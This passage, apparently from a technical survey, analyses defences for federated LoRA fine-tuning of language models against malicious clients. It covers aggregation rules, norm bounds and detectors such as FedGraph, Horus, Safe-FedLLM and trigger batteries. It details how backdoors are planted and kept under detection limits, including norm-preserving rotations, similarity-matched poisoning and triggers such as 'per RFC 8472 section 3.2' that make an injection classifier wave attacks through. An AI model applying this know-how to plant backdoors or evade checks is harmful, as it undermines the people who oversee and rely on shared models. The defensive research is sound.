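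The server can compute the norm of each cross term with almost no extra work. The norm of A_iB_j depends only on A_iᵀA_i and B_jB_jᵀ, which the server has already computed to measure the clients' own products. For ten clients at rank 16, all 90 cross-term norms take another 23,040 multiply-adds. Checking these norms would expose the pair (100, 0) and (0, 100), but not the pair (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose cross terms have ordinary norms and the wrong sign.

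To identify the client responsible for a large ĀB̄, the server can recompute ĀB̄ without each client in turn and measure how much it changes. In the example with nine honest clients and one that reverses both signs, leaving out the malicious client changes the product by 36% of its original norm, while leaving out an honest one changes it by 3.5%. Measuring all ten differences takes about 84 million multiply-adds, less than a third of the number needed to form one dense product. This method is also untested in practice, and it could miss several attackers with interchangeable roles, because removing one would leave the others' contribution in place.

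### Changing the aggregation rule

The server can instead replace factor averaging with a rule under which limits on each client's product also limit the combined update. The simplest is FFA-LoRA, introduced in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which freezes one factor and trains only the other. FLoRA (Wang, Shen and colleagues) stacks all the clients' factors, while FedEx-LoRA (Singhal and colleagues) adds a correction to the product of the averaged factors.

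The table compares these methods with GLoRA for ten clients at rank 16 in the running example. The download is the number of values each client receives per round, relative to factor averaging.

| Method | Update the model receives | Download | Does a limit on every client's product limit the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor averaging | Product of the averaged factors | 1 | No |
| FFA-LoRA | Average of the products | 0.5 | Yes |
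| FLoRA | Average of the products | 10 | Yes |
| FedEx-LoRA | Average of the products | Up to 10 | Yes, if the correction is complete |
| GLoRA | Average of the products, within shared directions | 1 at rank 16 | Yes |

The limit on each client's product also holds for the averaged update, because an average can't have a larger norm than the largest matrix in it. If every client's product has a norm of at most c and all clients are weighted equally, one malicious client among ten contributes at most c/10. If the server instead weights clients by the number of examples they report, it should cap the weights, because a malicious client could exaggerate its number.

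#### Freezing one factor

In the notation used here, FFA-LoRA freezes the random starting B and trains A. (Its name, "Federated Freeze A", uses the convention that swaps the two letters.) Every client uses the same B, so the update the server applies, ĀB, is exactly the average of the clients' products A_iB. A client can't change that average by refactorising its update without also changing its product, as long as the server uses its own copy of B and ignores any that a client sends.

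FFA-LoRA also simplifies the norm check. The rows of a random B are nearly perpendicular when they have 4,096 entries each, so the norm of A_iB is proportional to the norm of A_i to within about 6% at rank 16. If the server makes the rows exactly perpendicular and of length 1, the two norms are equal, and the server can limit the norm of the product by limiting the norm of A_i.

Fixing a random B limits flexibility, because every update must lie in the span of its 16 rows. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves that if a better solution lies outside that span, training can't get closer to it than the distance between the solution and the span. When Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, FFA-LoRA averaged 77.4%, compared with 83.6% for FedIT and 86.0% for FedEx-LoRA. But FFA-LoRA did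 better than FedIT when Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B to write code, solving 38.5% of problems compared with 28.8%.

A variant called RoLoRA trains A in one round and B in the next. Each round still averages only one factor, so the result is exact, and neither factor stays frozen throughout. In the same paper's tests with ten clients, RoLoRA averaged 87.9% on five language tasks, compared with 82.6% for FFA-LoRA. It was less reliable at rank 16, where its accuracy on MNLI averaged 72% and varied greatly between runs.

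#### Stacking the factors

FLoRA places the clients' A matrices side by side and stacks their B matrices vertically. Multiplying the two resulting matrices gives the sum of A_iB_i with no cross terms. The server applies each client's weight to only one factor, since applying it to both would square it. Clients can use different ranks.

Stacking requires no matrix multiplication at the server, but ten clients at rank 16 produce a pair of rank 160 that every client must download. Wang and colleagues consider the extra traffic negligible next to the initial download of the full model. It matters more when clients already hold the model or training lasts many rounds. *FLoRIST* (2025) reduces the traffic by decomposing the stacks, without forming the full matrix, and dropping small singular values, which makes the result approximate. Dropping them cannot increase the norm, so the limit on the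 total still holds.

After each round, clients add the stacked update to their copy of the model and start again with new factors. This makes uploads easier to check, because each product contains only the latest round's change. But *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that the new factors keep nothing from the previous shared ones, which adds substantial noise to training even though the aggregation has no error.

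#### Adding a correction

FedEx-LoRA averages the factors as FedIT does, then subtracts ĀB̄ from the average of the products and adds the difference to the frozen weights. The model receives the exact average, and clients continue training from Ā and B̄. Singhal and colleagues report 2% to 9% more traffic than FedIT over five rounds with three models, but their totals include sending the full model at the start. The correction has rank up to (N − 1)r, or 144 for ten clients in the running example. Sending it with Ā and B̄ takes as many values as sending FLoRA's stacks.

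The server can send a compressed correction instead, but then a limit on the products no longer guarantees a limit on the total, so the server would have to measure the final sum. For example, if a client inflates ĀB̄ by submitting 100A and B/100, the correction has to cancel most of ĀB̄, and whatever the compression discards stays uncancelled in the model.

Even when the server corrects the averaged update exactly, clients can start the next round with poor factors. In the scalar example with (1, 1) and (−1, −1), FedEx-LoRA changes the model by 1, as both clients intended, but gives them Ā = 0 and B̄ = 0 for the next round. Gradient descent then cannot change either factor, because the gradient of each is multiplied by the other. Singhal and colleagues show that starting factors matter among honest clients too. When they kept the combined weights exact but gave clients newly initialised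 factors after each round, the average score on six language tests fell from 84.4 to 53.5. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that FLoRA, which also restarts the factors, outperformed FedIT on larger LLaMA models, so the effect probably depends on the model and training settings. A server using FedEx-LoRA should therefore check Ā and B̄ as well as the exact update.

#### Aggregating in a shared basis

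GLoRA projects the average of the clients' products onto the shared directions before applying it. A projection can't increase the norm, so any limit on the norms of the clients' products also holds for the projected average. If the server keeps enough directions to span every client's columns, at most 160 in this example, the result is the exact average. If the server keeps fewer, it discards the directions that clients share least. Each client then receives a version truncated to its own rank.

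For ten clients, the published operation-count formula gives about 214 million multiply-adds per matrix, whereas forming all ten products takes 2.7 billion. In Chen, Liu and Zhu's timings on SST-2, aggregation took 2.2 to 8.3 seconds, depending on how many directions the server kept. Factor averaging took 1.3 seconds, and a method that formed and decomposed the dense average took 70.7 seconds.

GLoRA would need a change before a server could rely on it against attackers. Clients convert A_i into perpendicular columns of length 1, and the proof of invariance depends on their doing so correctly. A malicious client could multiply those columns by 10 and divide its other matrix by 10. This would leave the product unchanged but increase the client's influence on the choice of shared directions a hundredfold. The server can prevent this by doing the conversion itself, which takes a few million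 multiply-adds per client.

The choice of directions also ignores the size of each update, which Chen, Liu and Zhu list as a limitation. A client with a negligible product influences the choice as much as one with a large product. If the server keeps only a few directions, two attackers that submit the same directions could displace those that only one honest client uses. The honest client's contribution would disappear while the norm of the total stayed within its limit.

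Some other alignment methods do not apply the average of the products. In FedRot-LoRA, clients rotate their factors to match the previous shared factors before uploading the result. This reduced the aggregation error by a factor of 9 to 27 in five tests, but *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) notes that averaging aligned factors still doesn't generally give the exact result. A malicious client could skip the rotation, so the server would have to perform it.

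Qiao and colleagues go further and rewrite each client's update using the server's reference directions before averaging. Rewriting preserves the norm of the client's product but can change its direction. For example, a rank-one update with a consistency score of 0.5 becomes a matrix at 60 degrees to the one the client submitted. A limit on the norm of the original product therefore still holds after rewriting, but the result of a similarity test may not, so the server should apply similarity tests to the rewritten update.

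### Using Freivalds' check on the aggregation step

With an exact aggregation method such as FLoRA or FedEx-LoRA, the update that the server is about to apply should equal the average of the clients' products, so the server can test it with Freivalds' check. It draws a secret vector x, averages A_i(B_ix) over the clients, and compares the result with the update multiplied by x. With the correction in factored form, each probe takes about 2.6 million multiply-adds for ten clients in the running example.

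The check can detect a wrong weight, a missing client or a correction with the wrong sign if the error exceeds the rounding tolerance. It would reject factor averaging in most rounds even when the software worked correctly, because the product of the averaged factors contains cross terms that the average of the clients' products does not. For GLoRA with a reduced set of directions, the server has to project the clients' average before comparing it.

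## Malicious updates that stay within the norm bound

A norm bound limits how far an update moves the model's weights, but not which inputs the change affects. This holds whether the server applies the bound to each client's product or to the combined update. An attacker can therefore submit a harmful update that the server cannot distinguish from an honest one by its norm.

### Rotating an update leaves its size unchanged

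Let U and V be orthogonal matrices, d by d and k by k. Replacing A with UA and B with BVᵀ turns the product AB into U(AB)Vᵀ. Unlike refactorisation, which leaves AB unchanged, this produces a different matrix that responds to different inputs.

The server's size measurements are the same for both updates. The Gram matrix of UA is AᵀUᵀUA = AᵀA, and that of BVᵀ is BVᵀVBᵀ = BBᵀ. The Frobenius norm, singular values and effective rank of a product depend only on these two r by r matrices, as do the norms of the factors. If the attacker rotates only the input side and leaves A unchanged, the norm of every row of AB also stays the same.

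For example, let A be the column (1, 0) and B the row (1, 0). The product adds the first entry of the input to the first entry of the output. Rotating B by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), and the product then adds the second entry of the input instead. Both products have norm 1 and one nonzero singular value, also 1. If ordinary prompts produce the input (1, 0) and prompts containing a trigger produce (0, 1), the original product changes how the model responds to ordinary prompts, while the rotated one has an effect only when the trigger is present.

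Random probes don't help if the server records only the length of ABx. A vector x of independent standard normal entries has no preferred direction, so Vᵀx has the same distribution as x. It follows that ‖U(AB)Vᵀx‖ has the same distribution as ‖ABx‖. Written out,

‖ABx‖² = σ₁²z₁² + … + σ_r²z_r²,

where the σ's are the singular values of AB and the z's are independent standard normal variables. Extra probes estimate the singular values more precisely and reveal nothing else.

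An attacker who has chosen harmful directions can give them the singular values of an honest update, although randomly rotating an honest update would usually produce only noise. Attackers who don't match the singular values this way can leave traces. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used statistics of the singular values to separate poisoned adapters from benign ones with 100% accuracy.

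Rotating an update changes its similarity to other clients' updates. At d = k = 4096, a random rotation would leave it nearly perpendicular to every honest one. But the attacker can keep most of an honest update and add a small malicious part. If that part is perpendicular to the rest and holds 1% of the squared norm, the altered update's cosine similarity to the honest original is 0.995.

### The same norm can have very different effects

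Suppose an update has rank one, AB = εuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors. Its Frobenius norm is ε for any choice of u and v. For an activation x entering the layer, the update changes the output by ε(vᵀx)u, so the size of the change depends on how closely x lines up with v.

Let k = 4096 and let the activations have length 64, as they do when their entries have a typical size of 1. For an activation in a random direction, vᵀx has a standard deviation of 64/√4096 = 1, so the output changes by about ε. For an activation parallel to v, vᵀx is 64 and the output changes by 64ε. Testing random activations would almost never reveal this larger change, because each has only about a six in ten million chance of changing the output by more than 5ε.

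A low-rank update always has some gap between the typical change it causes and the largest possible change. The typical change, measured as a root mean square over random activations, equals the update's Frobenius norm. The largest possible change is 64 times the update's largest singular value. For a given Frobenius norm, that singular value is smallest when the update is spread evenly over all its directions.

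| Directions sharing the update equally | Each singular value | Typical change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε | ε | 64ε |
| 4 | ε/2 | ε | 32ε |
| 16 | ε/4 | ε | 16ε |

Every rank-16 update, honest or malicious, therefore changes some activation at least 16 times as much as a typical random one. Limiting the largest singular value to ε/4 would reduce the attacker's maximum change from 64ε to 16ε. Reducing it further would require a smaller norm bound, which would also restrict honest clients, whose updates also need to act strongly on the activations their own data produces.

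Real activations aren't random, and an attacker may not find a direction that triggered inputs use and ordinary inputs avoid. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, proved that suitable weight changes exist under certain conditions. They consider a fully connected network and change one layer so that the activations of ordinary examples pass through as before, while those of chosen rare examples produce a different result. The norm of the change is at most

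η√n/s,

where n is the number of rare examples, η is the size of the input perturbation that would fool the unmodified network, and s is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations. If the rare activations are nearly combinations of ordinary ones, s is small and the attacker may need a larger norm.

For n rare examples, the formula in their proof gives a change of rank at most n, so a rank-16 LoRA update could hold the change for up to 16 of them. But the proof also requires the activations of all the examples to be linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more activations than the layer has inputs. A language model produces an activation for every token, so a few thousand words of ordinary text would exceed this limit in a layer with 4096 inputs. The construction therefore can't guarantee that such a model's ordinary behaviour stays exactly the same.

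Measurements on real adapters suggest that backdoors can work with much less than a 64-fold difference. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 75 backdoored adapters for five language models. They scored each prompt by how strongly it activated the input-side factor (B here) and how concentrated that activation was in a few tokens. Prompts with a trigger scored higher than clean prompts in every adapter, but the median ratio was only 1.78. The score isn't the length of ABx, so this ratio is not directly comparable to the 64-fold difference.

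### Small changes add up over rounds

Let τ now stand for the norm bound and α for a malicious client's weight in the average, instead of the rounding tolerance and LoRA's scaling constant. When the server averages the clients' products, this client can move the model by at most ατ in one round. Over T rounds it can move the model by at most

αTτ,

and it reaches this total by pushing in the same direction every time. One of ten equally weighted clients could contribute 10τ over 100 rounds. If its updates pointed in unrelated directions, as random noise would, they would typically add up to only α√T τ, or τ. Under factor averaging, cross terms can add a little more in each round.

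Honest clients' training may undo some of this. If it removes a fraction h of the accumulated change each round, the total approaches ατ/h instead of growing indefinitely. With α = 0.1, the limit is 0.2τ for h = 0.5 and 10τ for h = 0.01. Honest training will remove little of a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in honest clients' data, because the backdoor doesn't affect their results. Gradient Assembly Poisoning also relies on small changes that accumulate.

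The server can limit the model's total distance from its starting point, but that limit has to leave room for the distance that honest training adds. It can also look for clients whose updates keep pointing in the same direction. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, a 2020 paper on attacks coordinated across rounds, has each worker send a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging cancels most of the random variation between batches of data but preserves a persistent malicious push, which makes the push easier to detect.

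This protection depends on the same workers being malicious throughout. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) gives a three-worker example in which the malicious role passes from one worker to another, and training drifts away from the best solution despite the running averages. Running averages are also less useful when the server selects each client only occasionally, because the server then has little recent history for any client.

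### The dispute over norm clipping

Sun and colleagues argued early on for norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update that exceeds the bound. In their tests on handwritten digits, a tight enough bound stopped even an attacker that knew the bound and trained within it. A looser bound failed on its own but worked once the server also added a little random noise to the model. Honest clients in these tests could hold correctly labelled examples of the digits under attack. Sun and colleagues also warned that an attacker who could plan over many rounds might find a better strategy.

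A year later, Wang and colleagues reported attacks that got past norm clipping. The attacks targeted rare inputs that honest clients were unlikely to hold: photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks, sevens from old Swedish church records labelled as ones, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled as negative. In their main comparison, the attacker took part once every ten rounds and got past all five defences tested by keeping its updates within a carefully chosen norm.

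The attack weakened when honest clients also held correctly labelled examples of the rare inputs, but it remained fairly strong when they held half of them. This difference in data largely explains why the two studies disagreed.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation in *RoFL* by attacking common and rare inputs under the same bounds. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and in most comparisons set the bound at 1.5 times the median norm of the clients' updates. One malicious client took part in every round, among 30 selected clients for the digits and 40 for the photographs.

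| Attack with a norm bound | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One round only, common or rare inputs | fails | fails |
| Every round, common inputs | below 10% success throughout | below 10% success throughout |
| Every round, rare inputs | 50% success after 75 rounds | 50% success after 500 rounds |

Without a bound, a single client could insert a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for the photographs. The bound prevented this even when the attacker adapted to it. With the bound in place, an attacker that manipulated weights directly did little better than a client that followed the protocol and trained on poisoned data. This result is the strongest evidence for using a norm bound, because scaling an update takes little skill and only one compromised client.

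But when Lycklama and colleagues added an artificial trigger, a pattern of pixels, to the common inputs, the attack's success rose by more than 85 percentage points for the digits and 25 for the photographs. The pattern had turned common inputs into rare ones. Backdoors in language models often use an unusual word or phrase in the same way, so the results for rare inputs are probably a better guide to them.

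*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes a broader case for simple defences. It argues that researchers often assume far too many compromised clients. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, compromising 25% of clients would mean controlling 250 million devices. With 1% of clients compromised, attacks on systems with robust defences reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm bounds protected the model as well as more elaborate methods did. However, these attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the results don't show that norm bounds stop backdoors.

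The number of clients matters when applying this work to federated LoRA. Lycklama and colleagues consider persistent attacks unlikely in large systems, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to be selected regularly. In a federation of ten hospitals, a single malicious client is 10% of the clients and can take part in every round. In the tests on common inputs, the attack on digits had almost no success when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of the selected clients, but its success rate exceeded 50% at 26.7%. One malicious client in ten falls between these values. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such organisations are less likely to attack, since contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software, but this doesn't make the norm bound more effective against an attack that does occur.

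Methods that reject unusual updates can also exclude honest clients. Wang and colleagues tested Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others. When they gave ten honest clients correctly labelled Southwest photographs, Krum never selected an update from any of the ten.

### Poisoned data held by honest clients

A backdoor can also enter the model when every client is honest. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) consider an attacker who plants poisoned examples in public or crowd-sourced data. Clients follow the protocol but train on this data without knowing that some examples are poisoned.

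Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on two sets of factual questions, using ten clients, rank-4 LoRA and 100 rounds of training. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or one of several meaningless strings, such as "cf". They first spread the poisoned examples evenly across the clients. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 70%. It levelled off near 95% once the poisoned share reached 6%, and at 10% it was between 93% and nearly 100%, depending on the model, questions and trigger. Accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly.

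A rank of 4 was therefore enough for both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The backdoor also seems to be more effective when the poisoned data is spread evenly across clients. Its success rate was over 70% in that case, but just over 60% when only four of the ten clients had poisoned data, at a rate of 10%. If the 10% rate refers to each affected client's own data, 4% of all the data was poisoned, twice as much as in the evenly spread case.

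Zhao and colleagues tested three defences while varying the share of affected clients. Krum and FreqFed, which analyses the frequency components of updates, kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as affected clients were a minority. Both failed once affected clients were the majority, because such methods treat the most common kind of update as normal, and most updates then carried the backdoor. With FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule such as the median, the attack success rate rose even when most clients were clean.

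They did not test a norm bound, but there is little reason to expect one to work better. The updates come from ordinary training on mostly clean data, so their norms need not be large. If most clients were affected, their updates would also determine a limit based on the median. Excluding clients would not address the cause, which lies in their data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) therefore focuses its defence on the data.

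A server that starts checking updates late in training could find only normal ones while the backdoor is already in the model. Zhao and colleagues compared the average updates of affected and clean clients to estimate a backdoor direction, then measured how much of the combined update lay along it. This share rose quickly, peaked and then declined. It declined because the shared model had learned the backdoor, so poisoned examples no longer caused much error and contributed little to the update. The server can't make this measurement itself, since it doesn't know which clients are affected.

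### Attacks designed to stay inside the limits

Some attacks in 2026 are designed to look honest on the measurements that servers use. Cai and colleagues' attack on federated LoRA, for example, keeps the distance and similarity of its updates within the range of honest updates. They tested it on three small language models that sorted news articles and questions by topic. The table shows the reported fall in the shared model's accuracy.

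| Model | News articles | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | about 10% | about 8.1% |
| Pythia | about 26% | about 13% |
| Qwen2.5 | about 5.8% | about 11% |

The malicious updates closely overlapped honest ones in both their distance from the combined update and their similarity to other clients' updates. Two older attacks stood out on both measures. The manipulated Qwen2.5 model also justified its mistakes fluently. For instance, it classified a report about Walmart's weak sales as world news and explained that Walmart operates globally.

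The results don't show a clear rule for choosing the rank, and lowering it is not a dependable defence. On the questions, Qwen2.5's accuracy under attack rose from 53.9% at rank 8 to 60.2% at rank 256. Pythia's fell from 49.1% at rank 8 to 44.8% at rank 32, then rose to 53.3% at rank 128. All these values were well below the accuracy without an attack, which was 68.3% for Qwen2.5 and 64.0% for Pythia.

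Unlike a backdoor, this attack lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a server with a trustworthy test set could detect the damage even though each update looked normal. It might still have difficulty identifying the client responsible.

Similar work outside LoRA suggests that other kinds of limit have the same problem. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, studied defences that use the clients' gradients to define a trusted region with a hard, soft or semi-soft boundary. They report that gradients inside the boundary could still poison the model, and that their attack seriously threatened mainstream defences on benchmark datasets.

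### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All the attacks above evade particular tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient test can find a backdoor. What the proofs establish depends on how much the tester can see.

If the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The attacker uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ would require forging a signature.

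A server in federated LoRA sees the weights, so the relevant guarantee is that a backdoor stays undetectable even to a tester with the complete model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simpler kinds of model: classifiers trained on random Fourier features (fixed, randomly chosen transformations of the input) and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both cases, the attacker follows the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for Fourier features assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, and the proof for the network assumes that a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard to detect.

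No published proof appears to extend this guarantee to LoRA. The proofs rely on features that stay random, but LoRA training normally changes both factors. FFA-LoRA is closer to the setting of the proofs because it keeps a random B fixed, but clients cannot tamper with B if the server draws it. Averaging and further training might also damage a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further gradient descent, but leave open how far this is possible for the backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who sees the weights.

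Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network differs anywhere from the correct function is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method solves every case. Particular backdoors may still be easy to find.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor cannot be cryptographically hidden when its trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model must learn the rule from those examples for the backdoor to be installed. A defender who knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples can run that procedure and learn the rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

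Kaneko tested this by fully fine-tuning four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, without LoRA. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's model distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both stayed close to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

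The result is of limited use to a federated server because it requires representative examples of triggered and ordinary inputs, which a server with no access to client data will rarely have. It also doesn't cover a malicious client that writes its factors directly instead of training them on poisoned labels. Kaneko notes that earlier researchers wrote cryptographic backdoors directly into transformer weights. It is unknown whether such a backdoor could fit into a rank-16 update, stay within a norm bound and survive averaging with honest clients' updates.

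## Further checks on direction, behaviour and training

For more protection than a norm bound gives, a server can compare the directions of the clients' updates, test how the combined model behaves, or check that an update came from the prescribed training. These checks catch different attacks, and some backdoors pass all of them.

### Comparing clients with one another

FedGraph, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, looks for clients whose updates agree too closely. In each round the server takes these steps:

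1. Subtract the shared factors from each client's upload and compute the cosine similarity of every pair of results.
2. Treat each client as a point in a graph and join two clients if their similarity exceeds 0.8.
3. Describe each client by three numbers: how many neighbours it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the graph.
4. Group clients with similar numbers, using a clustering algorithm that accepts only a group containing more than half of them.
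5. Give every client outside that group a weight of zero.

The procedure needs an honest majority, but no clean data or examples of attacks. Honest clients must occupy similar positions in the graph, but they don't have to agree with one another. In one published example with four attackers among ten clients, each attacker had the other three as neighbours, and the honest clients had no neighbours. In another, the six honest clients were all joined to one another.

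The table averages the results for five backdoor attacks on LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

| Attackers among ten clients | Attackers excluded | Honest clients excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 85% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 65% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 2.3% |

With four attackers, two older defences excluded at most 23% of the attackers on average, but about half of the honest clients. FedGraph does much worse against a lone attacker, which has no neighbours and so looks like an honest client without neighbours. At the rates in the table, the server would exclude about one honest client per round, but the attacker in only one round out of three. Chen and colleagues reply that a lone attacker achieves little. Without any defence, its backdoor worked on about 10% of triggered prompts on average, although one of the five attacks reached 37%.

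The average for three attackers includes an attack called Sleeper, which FedGraph mostly failed to stop. Sleeper's trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2024". FedGraph excluded only 17% of the attackers, and the backdoor worked on 34% of triggered prompts, slightly more than with no defence. With very uneven data and four Sleeper attackers, FedGraph caught only 56% of the attackers and wrongly excluded 15% of the honest clients. Attacks meant to make the model mislabel the sentiment of a sentence still had success rates near 40% under FedGraph. However, the model gave the attacker's answer about as often without the trigger, so most of these apparent successes were probably ordinary errors.

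With 50 clients, FedGraph increased aggregation time from 0.11 to 0.75 seconds, which made each round about 20% longer. The clients trained for only two steps in that test, so the relative increase would be smaller in a normal round. The effect on the model's general quality is hard to judge because perplexity was 353 with FedGraph and over 250,000 with plain averaging, which suggests that something other than the choice of defence had gone wrong.

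FedGraph compares the factors, so attackers could each apply a different refactorisation to stop their uploads from resembling one another. Under factor averaging, their contributions would then partly cancel, but under exact aggregation they would add up as before. To prevent this, the server can compare the clients' changes in AB instead, using the inner products described earlier. That still wouldn't stop Cai and colleagues' attack, which keeps the similarity between its updates and other clients' updates within the range seen among honest clients.

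### Looking at one factor

Horus, the method in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, examines only B, the input-side factor, which the paper calls LoRA-A. The singular values of the other factor, A, varied so much among honest clients that a test based on them would raise many false alarms. For each client, the server computes how evenly B's singular values are spread and what share of their sum belongs to the five largest. It scores the client by how far these two measures lie from the round's averages, and excludes clients whose score is above the 95th percentile. The test needs no clean data or labelled attacks, and takes about a million multiply-adds per matrix in the running example.

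In tests on small photographs under one attack, the final model was 48.4% accurate when the server scored B, 37.6% when it scored A and 39.8% when it scored both. Across three image datasets and six attacks, Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 settings. The experiments used image classifiers instead of language models, and the paper reports accuracy but not detection or false-alarm rates.

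The percentile rule alone determines some of those rates. With ten clients, the usual interpolated 95th percentile falls between the two highest scores, so the server excludes exactly one client every round. Two of the ten clients in the experiments were attackers, so Horus could exclude at most one of the two per round. When nobody is attacking, it always excludes an honest client. A limit taken from trusted training runs would avoid both problems.

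A malicious client can also refactorise the product to give B any set of nonzero singular values. The server would have to limit B's distance from the broadcast B as well, or score the product's singular values.

### Classifiers trained on LoRA updates

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses A, the factor that Horus ignores. It joins the changes in A for every adapted matrix in the model's first layer into one vector and scales it to length 1, so that only its direction counts. A linear classifier then estimates the probability that the client is malicious. The server trains this classifier before federated training starts, using labelled updates from simulated honest and malicious clients.

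They tested three versions on Llama 3.1 8B with ten clients, three of them malicious. The malicious clients trained on harmful questions and answers, without a trigger. The ranges cover four combinations of data.

| Version | What the classifier examines | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The change in A over the whole round | 100% | 2.5–7.5% |
| Step | The change in A after each training step | 98–100% | 4.8–11.8% |
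| Shadow | A second adapter that the client trains only for this check | 100% | 0% |

The server reduces a suspicious client's weight in the average instead of excluding the client. In one combination, the attack lowered the share of harmful requests the model handled safely from 91% to 52%, and the three versions of the defence brought it back to between 84% and 92%. Training took 3.2% longer. The shadow version also nearly doubled training memory, from 21 to 41 gigabytes.

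The shadow version has the best results, but it's the easiest to cheat because a malicious client can train the shadow adapter on clean data and the real one on harmful data. The attackers in these tests did not try this. The client version is a sounder basis for a server-side check because it examines a factor that the server will use.

The classifier also requires all clients to start from the same random factors, and each base model needs its own classifier. Precision fell as the shared model changed, so in the client and step versions the server stops updating its trust scores after the first 20 of 100 rounds. A client that behaves well for 20 rounds could therefore attack in the remaining 80 with a good score. The labelled updates and the tests used different conversations from the same collections, so performance against an unfamiliar attack is unknown. Backdoors may be harder to detect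 than these attacks, because a client planting one can train mostly on ordinary data.

The two methods differ on which factor is informative. Labels may explain this, since a classifier can use them to learn which changes in A accompany harmful data, while Horus detects only shifts in A's singular values. No one appears to have compared the two factors on the same language model.

### Testing the combined model

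Before broadcasting new factors, the server can add their product to the original weights and run the resulting model on trusted prompts. This requires neither an honest majority nor access to individual updates. It detects attacks that change ordinary behaviour if the prompts cover that behaviour. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, when two of ten clients trained on harmful data, the share of harmful requests handled safely fell from 91% to 61%. The score on a test of general helpfulness rose from 2.7 to 3.2 out of ten, so a server running only that test would have recorded an improvement.

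Backdoors are harder to find this way. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, outside any federation, to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack a language model. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones taught an adapter to label an injection as harmless if it began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". This worked on all 60 injections in the test set. Accuracy on the unaltered test set was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poison.

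Lelle looked for such backdoors with a trigger battery, a list of 21 phrases placed in front of known injections. For each phrase, the tester records how often the model lets the injection through. A high average rate suggests a backdoor that responds to many phrases, while a large gap between the highest rate and the average suggests one that responds to only a few.

The test covered 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. With the full battery, each statistic caught all 30. Removing the exact trigger made no difference, because the battery still contained other references to RFCs (internet standards documents), which also set off the backdoor. With all RFC references removed, the gap caught 25 adapters and the average caught 26. The missed adapters all had weak backdoors and were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. Neither statistic flagged a clean adapter, but Lelle set the thresholds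 just high enough to clear all four, so the real false-alarm rate is unknown.

The thresholds from this model also classified all 11 adapters correctly in small tests on a larger Qwen model and a Llama model. However, the text that triggers a backdoor can differ between models. The Llama adapters learned to respond to the opening "per" instead of "RFC", and the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" triggered two of them 85% to 90% of the time. With a different trigger, built from common words about a system override, the gap statistic failed completely when the battery contained nothing similar, so a server can't assume that a list of plausible phrases will include one close to the attacker's.

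Lelle also tried to find the poisoned adapters from their weights alone, by calculating how much the norm of AB, adjusted for matrix dimensions, varied across all 196 adapted matrices. This took under a second per adapter and separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, although the lowest poisoned value was only 1% above the highest clean one. On the seven-billion-parameter model, the AUC fell to 0.645 because the random starting factors affected the norms more than the poison did. A threshold calibrated at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

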